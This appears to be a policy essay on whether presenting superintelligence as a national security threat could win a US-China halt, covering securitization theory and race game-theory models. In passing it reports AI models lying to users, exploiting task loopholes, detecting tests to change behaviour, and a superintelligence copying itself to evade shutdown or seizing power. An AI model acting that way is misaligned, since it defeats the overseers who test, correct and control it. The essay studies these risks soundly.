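# Framing superintelligence as a national security threat to win support for a halt

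## The proposal and the four claims it rests on

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies have said they are trying. Some researchers and campaigners think the attempt will end in catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction, and want governments to agree to stop it. Some of them hope to achieve this by convincing defence ministries and intelligence agencies that superintelligence threatens the survival of the state. They think these institutions could then make a halt politically achievable. Critics expect the same message to start a race to build superintelligence first.

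### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

Writers usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence could surpass people in intelligence as much as people surpass frogs. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems that are good at AI research could help build systems that are even better at it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues add that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years, and that many people now expect it within a decade.

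President Trump has tried to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence", as ABC News reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...* (2026). An American official who uses the term may therefore mean ordinary chatbots.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its makers intend. This is difficult because an automated training process, rather than an engineer writing code line by line, sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights that together produce a modern model's behaviour. Developers can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with particular outputs. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.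 They add that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts, which they see as failure at a far easier version of the alignment problem.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human control in a way people cannot reverse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term for a more specific outcome, in which AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals, probably causing extinction. They expect this by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

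An alignment pessimist thinks people will probably not learn in time how to make superintelligence do what its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated this view in a post on 1 April 2022 that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke. The post opened by calling it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

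### What a halt would stop and what it would leave running

Pessimists want a halt because they think alignment research needs far more time than it will get. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, think the research may take decades, while AI capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Their halt would last until researchers had good reason to be confident that work could resume safely. People who are less pessimistic can still follow the argument. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They call even that risk unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

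A halt is an enforced stop to the development of superintelligence, normally by agreement between states, and it leaves most existing AI in use. Under the MIRI draft, states would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ total arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that upper limit. States would also outlaw some research into better algorithms, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation. People could keep using existing models. Anyone could own a small cluster of AI chips, up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025), but larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities.

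That is a strict version, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Other advocates propose different limits. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States, which they call unilateral disarmament, and want rules that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

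### Why pessimists look to security establishments

Many of the people who want a halt doubt that they can get one. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so any worthwhile halt needs at least the United States and China. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

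Political support for slowing AI grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination that same week. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and pressed for practical solutions. None of these actions stops a training run, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought competing incentives within the industry could make a slowdown unlikely even after the heads of rival firms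 had asked for one.

Advocates of a halt therefore want the support of the security establishment, meaning the defence ministry, armed forces, intelligence agencies, national security staff and the think tanks close to them. Heads of government listen to these people. When Trump set up a federal AI task force in October 2026, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, and the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Security officials also plan for disasters they think unlikely, such as a surprise nuclear attack, so they would take a one-in-ten chance of losing the country seriously, and an advocate need not persuade them that catastrophe is certain.

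They also have many of the tools needed to enforce a halt. States already use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to keep dangerous technology from spreading, and Miotti proposes using the same tools against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, intelligence agencies would help find the world's AI chips, and inspectors would check how their owners used them. Some of these tools already apply to AI. In 2026, as Miotti recounts, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both.

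The framing also appeals to supporters of a halt because arguments from national survival can override objections that would defeat an ordinary regulation. Political scientists call this securitization: presenting an issue to an audience as a threat to survival so that the audience accepts exceptional measures. A halt would be such a measure because it would stop very valuable research.

### The argument in four claims

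Futerman (2025), in *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, calls this route national security slowing and distinguishes it from slowing that comes out of public anger over jobs or out of fear for humanity as a whole. Set out as an argument, it needs four claims:

1. Superintelligence endangers the survival of the state that builds it, not only of that state's rivals.
2. Security officials can come to believe this.
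3. Believing it, they would back a halt over the alternatives.
4. Rival governments would come to believe it too, so the halt could be mutual.

Superintelligence differs from most weapons in the danger it poses to the state that builds it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from an assumption that people who favour racing already make, that superintelligence could overpower a superpower's armed forces. If so, they argue, a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the state that made it. They take no position on how likely that is. Leahy and Alfour make the same point more bluntly, describing superintelligence as an "enemy from within" that could seize power from the American government.

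As evidence that officials can come to believe this, advocates point to people who already do. Miotti lists Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among those who called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. Jon Wolfsthal, a former special assistant to the president for national security affairs, urged governments to take collective action and endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book making the pessimists' case to a general audience. All three had left office by then. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares do report that various Washington officials agree with them, but add that these officials lack the power to solve the problem unless many more join them, in the United States and abroad.

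An official who believes in the danger could still choose among several policies, which Barnett and Scher sort into a halt, a US national project, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage. Advocates of a halt think that an official who fully accepts that superintelligence would endanger whoever builds it will see nothing to gain from the national project. In Miotti's words, no country has an interest in "any actor, including itself" building a technology that could overpower every government's security forces.

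The same reasoning should then work in Beijing and Moscow. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understood the threat would sign a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives, much as North Korea has built nuclear weapons without using them. But they concede that if leaders thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try building it. Their case for a mutual halt therefore depends on foreign leaders seeing the danger as close to certain, not just serious.

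### The opposing worry

The message that superintelligence threatens the state combines two claims, that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and that nobody could control it. Critics fear that officials will accept only the first. An official who accepts the first claim but doesn't take the second seriously will conclude that the country must have superintelligence before its enemies do, and that the government should run a secret project to build it.

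In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) flatly predicts that if activists convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, the government will do what it has done with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years and "drive research and development for military purposes". Landau-Taylor argues that the activists have made this mistake before, when their warnings persuaded software entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and supremely powerful, and some of those entrepreneurs founded OpenAI.

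The worry already had some basis in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, as AI Frontiers noted in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. The task force under Clayton is led by a security official with direct access to the president, as advocates would wish, but Trump said its purpose was to make sure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". (The phrase covers all AI, so this is not an order to build superintelligence.) On secrecy, *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on how AI becomes a strategic matter, notes that security establishments can classify information, restrict who takes part in a programme and control how others see it. Outsiders who wanted to argue for a halt could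 be left without the facts or access to the discussions.

### Where the two sides part

The critics attack different claims. Landau-Taylor mainly denies that alarmed officials would back a halt, and also sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. Sarah Kreps objects to a halt, arguing in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. An official who accepted that argument would have a security reason to speed up.

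People who want the United States to win the race often grant that superintelligence is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known of them, acknowledges the risk of catastrophe but still calls for extreme acceleration to stay ahead of China. They mainly doubt that a mutual halt is possible. According to Katzke and Futerman, they regard a race as inevitable and think attempts at international cooperation may be dangerously naive. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to do so.

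Futerman co-wrote one of the main statements of the security argument and then warned that it is fragile. Officials might accept that superintelligence would be decisive but conclude that the threat is "China" rather than "the AI". They might also believe that their own data centres are safe from attack, or that China is hiding some of its own, and either belief would weaken the case for restraint. The argument also assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether it would.

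Advocates tend to think officials want to race because they don't yet fully understand the threat, and that more explanation would change their minds. Critics expect officials to stop at a partial understanding. Futerman's picture of a valley accommodates both views. As a government begins to take superintelligence seriously, the world first becomes less safe, because officials understand what they could gain before they understand the danger. It becomes safer again only if they go on to understand the threat in full. Whether anyone should try to alert the government therefore depends on how likely officials are to reach that full understanding, and on how safe the world would have been if the government had continued to pay little attention.

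## Threats to a nation and threats to humanity

Alarmed officials might back a halt or a race, depending partly on whom they think superintelligence threatens. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, used securitization theory, which describes how governments come to treat something as a security threat, to explain why governments so often respond to dangers facing all of humanity by competing with each other.

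### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security* (1998). They wanted to extend security studies beyond armies to economic, social and environmental dangers, while still distinguishing security problems from other political problems. For them, a problem becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as one. Such problems must be "staged as existential threats to a referent object" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). The referent object is whatever the speaker says might not survive. It is usually a state, but it can be an economy, a culture or a species.

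The speaker is normally an official or someone else with enough standing to be heard. After declaring the danger, the speaker asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The attempt to securitize the issue succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim.

In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, Rita Floyd mentions that during the coronavirus pandemic the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, suggested a law that would have let it force medical staff to work. The speaker was the state government, the referent object was the population, and the exceptional measure was compulsory work. Doctors, nurses and lawyers criticised the idea, so at least part of the audience accepted the danger but not the measure.

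Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, compares calling something a security matter to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words changes what people may do afterwards. A state representative who calls a development a security matter "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver was wary of this because elites ultimately decide what counts as security and can use the label for their own purposes. For an outsider, seeking major political change from them is like playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. Campaigners for a halt would be in this position even if they persuaded the security establishment that AI was an emergency.

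The theory explains persuasion and can't be used to determine whether a danger is real. A government can securitize a harmless thing or ignore a deadly one. Stritzel (2007) also found vagueness and internal tensions in the theory's account of speakers, audiences and the conditions that help a speaker succeed. The vagueness about audiences matters because a halt would have several. Intelligence officials might accept the argument while the president rejects it, or the US government might accept it while the Chinese government doesn't, and the theory gives little help in working out whose agreement would be enough.

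### Why great powers fall back on national security

Macrosecuritization is securitization that aims to protect something larger than a nation, here humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver introduced the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Earlier work on securitization had focused on states and similar groups, partly because such groups easily come to see each other as threats. A speaker who wants to protect all of humanity also has trouble finding an audience, since there is no world government to persuade.

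Another advantage of a nation as a referent object is that it has outsiders to define itself against. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) suggest in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that this strengthens its members' sense of who they are. Humanity has no outsiders, unless people come to see AI that way.

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears argued that people can now destroy their own civilisation, so nations depend on each other to survive, and neither armed force nor a balance of power protects any of them from the worst dangers. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed that governments make the survival of humankind the object of security policy. Sears warned that treating these dangers as national security problems could make them worse.

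Sears's doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), was an attempt to explain why governments keep failing to do this. According to its abstract, which the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces, the outcome depends on the great powers, because no world authority can speak or act for humanity's security. (In another paper Sears counted as a great power any state whose own capabilities could threaten humanity's existence, and found three: China, Russia and the United States.)

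These governments can see the danger as a threat to humanity, which states need to face together, or as a threat to the nation, which needs to be stronger than its rivals. The great powers have room to agree if the first view prevails, but if the second does, they put national power ahead of everyone's survival, because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

Sears named three conditions that decide which account wins:

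- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much power the domestic groups making each case have over the state, and what their interests are
- what political leaders believe about threats

Briefing security officials could affect the last two by changing what leaders believe and winning over people who already have influence in government. But it would not steady the balance of power between the United States and China, whose escalating rivalry Sears saw as a reason for concern.

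Sears studied three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Three cases can show how concern for the nation pushed out concern for humanity, but not how often this happens, and the AI case was still unfinished. The theory also risks being circular, because a government that puts national power first is, almost by definition, failing to put humanity first. Saying that one causes the other therefore explains little. The three conditions are more useful because an observer could check them before knowing how a case turned out.

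If Sears is right, the proposal to win a halt through the security establishment starts from the wrong referent object, the nation. Officials who think about protecting the nation have tended to worry about other nations. But the proposal's supporters see AI itself as the threat, including AI built at home, so their argument falls somewhere between Sears's two accounts.

### Three messages in one phrase

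E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking three questions of any security claim: security for whom, from what, and by whom? People who call AI a national security threat answer them in at least three different ways.

| Message | What is in danger | The enemy | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will have it | The nation, or an alliance of nations | A foreign government, usually China's | Build faster, keep chips and secrets from the rival |
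| Terrorists or criminals will misuse it | The public, and the state's monopoly on force | Small groups and individuals | Put safeguards on models, restrict who can use them |
| Nobody will control it | Humanity, and therefore every nation | The AI itself, whoever built it | Stop building it, at home as well as abroad |

Actual statements don't always fit clearly into one of these two categories. The easiest to classify comes from Project 2025, a policy agenda from more than a hundred conservative think tanks. It called on the United States to "Stop aiding the CCP's authoritarian approach to artificial intelligence" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). This describes a threat to a nation, since the enemy is a foreign government and the remedy is to stop helping it. An official could fully agree with it while believing that superintelligence is impossible, or that America should build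 it next year.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is harder to place. It listed security risks in "biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and other national security dangers" without naming an enemy. This sounds mostly like misuse, since people often worry about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen or criminals using it to break into a power company. But a hostile government could do the same things, and an AI system running a power grid could fail without anybody attacking it. The order also mentioned AI's "opacity and complexity", but as a difficulty in dealing with these risks.

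The best-known warning about extinction is ambiguous too. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The threat is clearly to humanity, but the statement doesn't say how people would go extinct, so a reader might think of AI escaping control or of a terrorist with an engineered virus. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety blamed "Unsafe development, deployment, or use", which covers both.

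This vagueness helps to gather signatures because people with different fears can all agree, but it is less helpful for winning a halt. An official could endorse the extinction statement and then ask for tighter controls on who can use AI, while leaving their own government free to build whatever it liked. The case for a halt depends on the more specific claim that a country's own superintelligence would endanger it, which none of the four sentences above includes.

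The three messages can still lead to some of the same policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that orders AI companies to protect their model weights so that China can't copy them. The motive is rivalry, but the order would also keep the weights away from terrorists and might slow the spread of dangerous systems. Governments could adopt many measures like this without choosing between the messages. They would have to choose if somebody asked them to stop their own best programme, because an official who fears a rival would want to speed it up.

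### How American institutions talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these patterns in 25 American speech acts, by which they meant documents, statements and articles that presented AI to the public or to policymakers. These came from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers used software to tag passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization". They counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together, then read the passages in context.

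Government texts presented AI and security in two ways. In the threat-based way, an adversary poses an urgent danger, and the government needs exceptional powers to meet it. In the risk-based way, the danger lies in conditions that might lead to harm later, often with no clear enemy, and the government should take precautions such as regulation and monitoring. Two texts fitted neither description. One, from the State Department in 2024, treated AI as an ordinary policy matter and described no threat.

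The clearest contrast was between Biden's executive order and a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Passages about regulation made up 20.32% of the coding in the order and 3.34% in the commission's report, while passages about militarization made up 1.60% and 10.67%. The commission referred to China 696 times.

Most of the scientific and technical texts took humanity as the referent object, and they too included both threat-based and risk-based framings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the extinction statement as threat-based because it puts AI beside nuclear war and demands urgent action. They classed the scientists' dialogues as risk-based because their statements ask for research and international governance. The scientists often used the word "catastrophic", with an urgency that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells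 did not find in the government documents. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* was one of the exceptions to the focus on humanity, as it presented China as the threat and the United States as the defender of the free world.

This roughly fits Sears's theory, since the people speaking for humanity were mostly outside government, while those inside it spoke for the nation. But the evidence is thin, because it consists of only 25 texts, all American and all selected by the researchers. A national security commission will naturally write about armies, so the contrast with the White House may only show that different offices have different jobs. The contrast may also come from a change of president, since most of the threat-based government texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise this possibility and say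 they can't settle it.

Counting words in a speech doesn't measure whether it persuaded its audience. The corpus also ends in 2024, before Trump's second term, so it can't show how the officials now in charge of American AI policy talk.

### Whether to treat AI as a security threat at all

If a problem becomes a security issue only when people agree to treat it as one, governments choose which problems to treat this way. Officials often describe suicide terrorism as a global threat, for example, although E-International Relations points out that it worries some people much more than others. A government does not have to handle AI through its defence ministry, and critics of the security framing think that doing so could create the danger the framing describes.

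Suppose the United States declares AI supremacy essential to its survival. It spends more on AI and takes less time over safety. China sees this and does the same. American officials can then cite China's programme to justify their original alarm, even if China had no such plans at the start. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that such competition makes governments less careful and international agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, a state that feared a rival was about to gain an insurmountable lead might bomb the rival's data centres.

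National security is therefore different from international security. A government can protect its own people from a rival in a way that leaves everyone, including its own people, in more danger. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes this argument about nuclear weapons. It argues that rival great powers have shaped how people think about national security, which has given those powers a justification for deterrence and obscured the case for protecting humanity. If that ends in nuclear war, the nations involved will have failed to secure their own survival, which national security was supposed to guarantee.

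Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that Sears can replace "the nation" with "humanity" and keep the rest of the theory. The modern language of security developed around national sovereignty in the 1940s and the Cold War, and it divides the world into us and them. They fear that on a planetary scale it could justify "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a few powerful governments deciding what everyone else must give up. A Chinese official might see an American plan to monitor the world's AI chips this way.

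Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather move AI towards ordinary politics. Governments already make drug companies and aircraft makers report on product safety without declaring an emergency, and they could require the same of AI developers. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that a system in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above some level of capability would probably need securitization first. A halt would require at least that much control, so campaigners who want one can't easily take the advice to avoid security language altogether.

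They can also reply that some dangers do threaten survival, and that a government which won't say so is failing its citizens. Floyd doesn't discuss AI but gives this reply a philosophical basis. States exist partly to protect their people, so they have a duty to deal with serious threats, starting with ordinary measures. When those fail, the duty becomes stronger. In Floyd's example, the fictional country of Gabenia has a dengue outbreak. If normal public health work demonstrably fails to reduce new infections, Gabenia must go further, perhaps by imposing curfews and sending soldiers to kill mosquitoes. A country that can't do this alone has a duty to ask others for help.

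Floyd argues that public alarm doesn't create a duty to take emergency action. Even if 70% of residents in a city with a severe drought demanded such action, the state wouldn't be obliged to take it until ordinary measures had been fully tried.

Alignment pessimists would struggle to meet Floyd's test, because governments have barely tried to regulate superintelligence by ordinary means and nobody can yet show that those means have failed. The pessimists would answer that this is a bad test for a disaster that happens only once. Gabenia can count its infections every week and adjust its policy, but if ordinary regulation of superintelligence failed in the way they fear, there might be no government left to try something stronger. The pessimists would therefore have to persuade officials to act on a forecast. Security establishments sometimes do, but most of the forecasts they are used to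 concern other countries.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful than Sears that a government thinking about its own security could end up protecting everyone. They think that whether officials set out to protect the nation or humanity matters less than how they frame the threat and what they do about it. AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and loss of control would all harm individual states, so a state could act against them out of self-interest and still make others safer. It could then seek agreements on whatever it couldn't handle alone. For this to happen, officials would have to worry more about these dangers than about losing to a rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect that to depend partly on how large an advantage officials think advanced AI would give whoever controlled it.

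## Why a government might fear a superintelligence of its own

The greater the advantage officials expect from superintelligence, the more they will want to get it before a rival does. Katzke and Futerman borrow the assumption of a large advantage from people who want a race, but argue that it should also make officials afraid to build superintelligence at all.

### The Manhattan trap

They argue that a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage, and if governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. A government that didn't know what superintelligence could do would have no reason to hurry.

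A decisive advantage would be hard to achieve. AI would have to improve suddenly, because a rival could keep up with gradual progress, or see the danger coming and interfere. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a rival that could still destroy American cities wouldn't have to obey American orders.

If all of this is true and the United States starts a crash programme, China's leaders would expect to lose their nuclear deterrent, and with it their independence, as soon as it succeeded, so they would have to act before then. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. In a war game they cite, states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

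The United States would be safe from a Chinese attack if China didn't understand what was happening, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the programme secret, but the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would be hard to hide, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the two countries would be so close that neither would have a lead that gave it time to work on safety. Better security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to bomb the programme.

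Rendall and colleagues also count war among the dangers of a race, but they are less sure it would happen. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise doubts that either country could credibly threaten to sabotage the other's programme. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a preventive attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Advocates of a halt are trying to end official disbelief in superintelligence, but that disbelief is part of what keeps the risk of war down.

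If the programme survived all this, its makers would still have to control what they had built. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, control is also more likely to fail. The sudden leap behind such an advantage would probably come from AI systems that improve AI, and methods that controlled one system might not work on a far more capable successor soon afterwards. A race would also draw people and computing power away from safety research.

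Developers might not see the failure coming. Rendall and colleagues note that two systems can behave identically in training while pursuing different goals, and the difference may appear only once people are relying on them. Testing helps less than it used to, because the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behavior in response. Switching off a misbehaving superintelligence might not work, since it could already have copied itself elsewhere.

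The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is political. A company, project leader or part of the security establishment that controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country, and could carry out a coup. In a shorter version of the argument for AI Frontiers, they ask how courts could enforce a ruling against whoever controlled it. An American programme meant to protect democracy from China might end it at home. Security officials may find this less alarming than other people do, since some of them would expect to be in control.

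Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", usually called an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but holds back only if it trusts the other to do so. In their payoff table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. By choosing these payoffs, they assume their conclusion. They justify the choice by saying that any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer not to build superintelligence. But a government might accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough prize, so the argument needs estimates of the risk and the prize.

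### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. Two states each choose to race or to halt. If both halt, each gets 0. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it gains W = 100, and its rival loses L = 100. If either state loses control, both lose C = 900. The probability of losing control is p if one state races and q if both do. If both race and neither loses control, each wins half the time.

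If its rival halts, a state that races has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pC, so halting is better once p exceeds W/(W + C), which here is 10%. If its rival races, a state that halts has an expected payoff of −(1 − p)L − pC. A state that also races has an expected payoff of −qC, because its chances of winning and losing cancel out.

| Risk if one races (p) | Risk if both race (q) | Racing alone | Halting alone | Both racing | Best choice |
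|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | +50 | −140 | −90 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20% | 25% | −100 | −260 | −225 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 30% | −100 | −260 | −270 | Halt, whatever the rival does |

With the risks at 5% and 10%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether or not its rival halts, so both race and get −90, although they could both have had 0. An agreement to halt wouldn't last without a way to punish cheating, because each side would gain by breaking it.

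At 20% and 25%, a state no longer gains by racing against a halted rival. The states are now in an assurance game, where mutual halting and mutual racing are both stable. A state that expects its rival to halt will halt too, but a state that expects its rival to race will also race, because its payoff is −225 if both race and −260 if it halts alone.

Raising q to 30% makes halting best in every case. A state that halts alone might still end up at its rival's mercy, but joining the race would add so much to the risk of catastrophe that the state is better off staying out.

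### What officials would have to believe

An official whose beliefs match the top row of the table thinks superintelligence has a one-in-twenty chance of destroying the country, and still has good reason to race. Advocates who persuade officials only that the danger is real may therefore achieve nothing. They have to raise an official's estimate of the risk above a threshold that depends on how the official weighs the catastrophe against the benefits of winning the race.

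*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by someone who teaches philosophy, uses nearly the same game. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence couldn't work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The threshold would be that high only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good. One reader pointed out that individual leaders might value victory very highly, because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader would accept a higher risk of catastrophe than the national interest justifies, and so would be harder to persuade to halt.

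Advocates can make a stronger case for a halt by counting other dangers along with loss of control. Suppose an official would stop a race only if the risk of disaster exceeded 10%, and puts the risk of losing control at 5% and the risk of an equally destructive war at 6%. Neither risk is enough alone, but together they exceed 10%. This is the best reason to keep war in Katzke and Futerman's argument, even if war is unlikely.

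In the assurance game, even an official who fully accepts the danger has reason to halt only if they expect the rival to halt too. That expectation can be fairly weak. With the numbers in the middle row, halting is the better bet if the rival is at least 26% likely to halt. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that inspections wouldn't need to be perfect.

Any advocates who hope to frighten a government into stopping alone would need a different argument, one about how much a second racer adds to the danger. If one racer brings a 20% risk, a second would have to raise it to about 29% before staying out became the better choice. An official who thinks the rival will probably destroy the world anyway has little reason to stay out.

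### What the published models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, was written for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments. In the model, the payoff is A for arriving first and B for arriving second, and c is the shared harm from recklessness. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from speeding up alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c. If it is smaller, they face an assurance game.

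In this model no country ever slows down alone. One reckless country imposes the whole cost c and a second adds nothing to it, so any country that expects its rival to speed up will speed up too. Abraham and colleagues therefore think countries will cooperate only if both governments believe the risks outweigh the gains and each can check what the other is doing. They also assume that somebody will certainly build AGI, so they are modelling a slowdown rather than a halt.

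Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue more directly that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. In their model, a state that wins the race recklessly has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is perfectly safe but more likely to lose. They measure the cost of catastrophe, here called k, against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

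k ≥ (a/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ)) × (its chance of losing an even contest) − 1

Here r is the 15% risk, and a is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a higher σ makes the result of the race more random.

If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below the first threshold, are in an assurance game between the two, and pause whatever the other does above the second. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because there is less reason to race towards something that may be unreachable. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

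The model also covers the case where one state is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning an even contest, it will pause once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, even if its rival races. But the state behind will keep racing until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. If the United States is ahead, then convincing Washington to pause is easier than convincing its rival.

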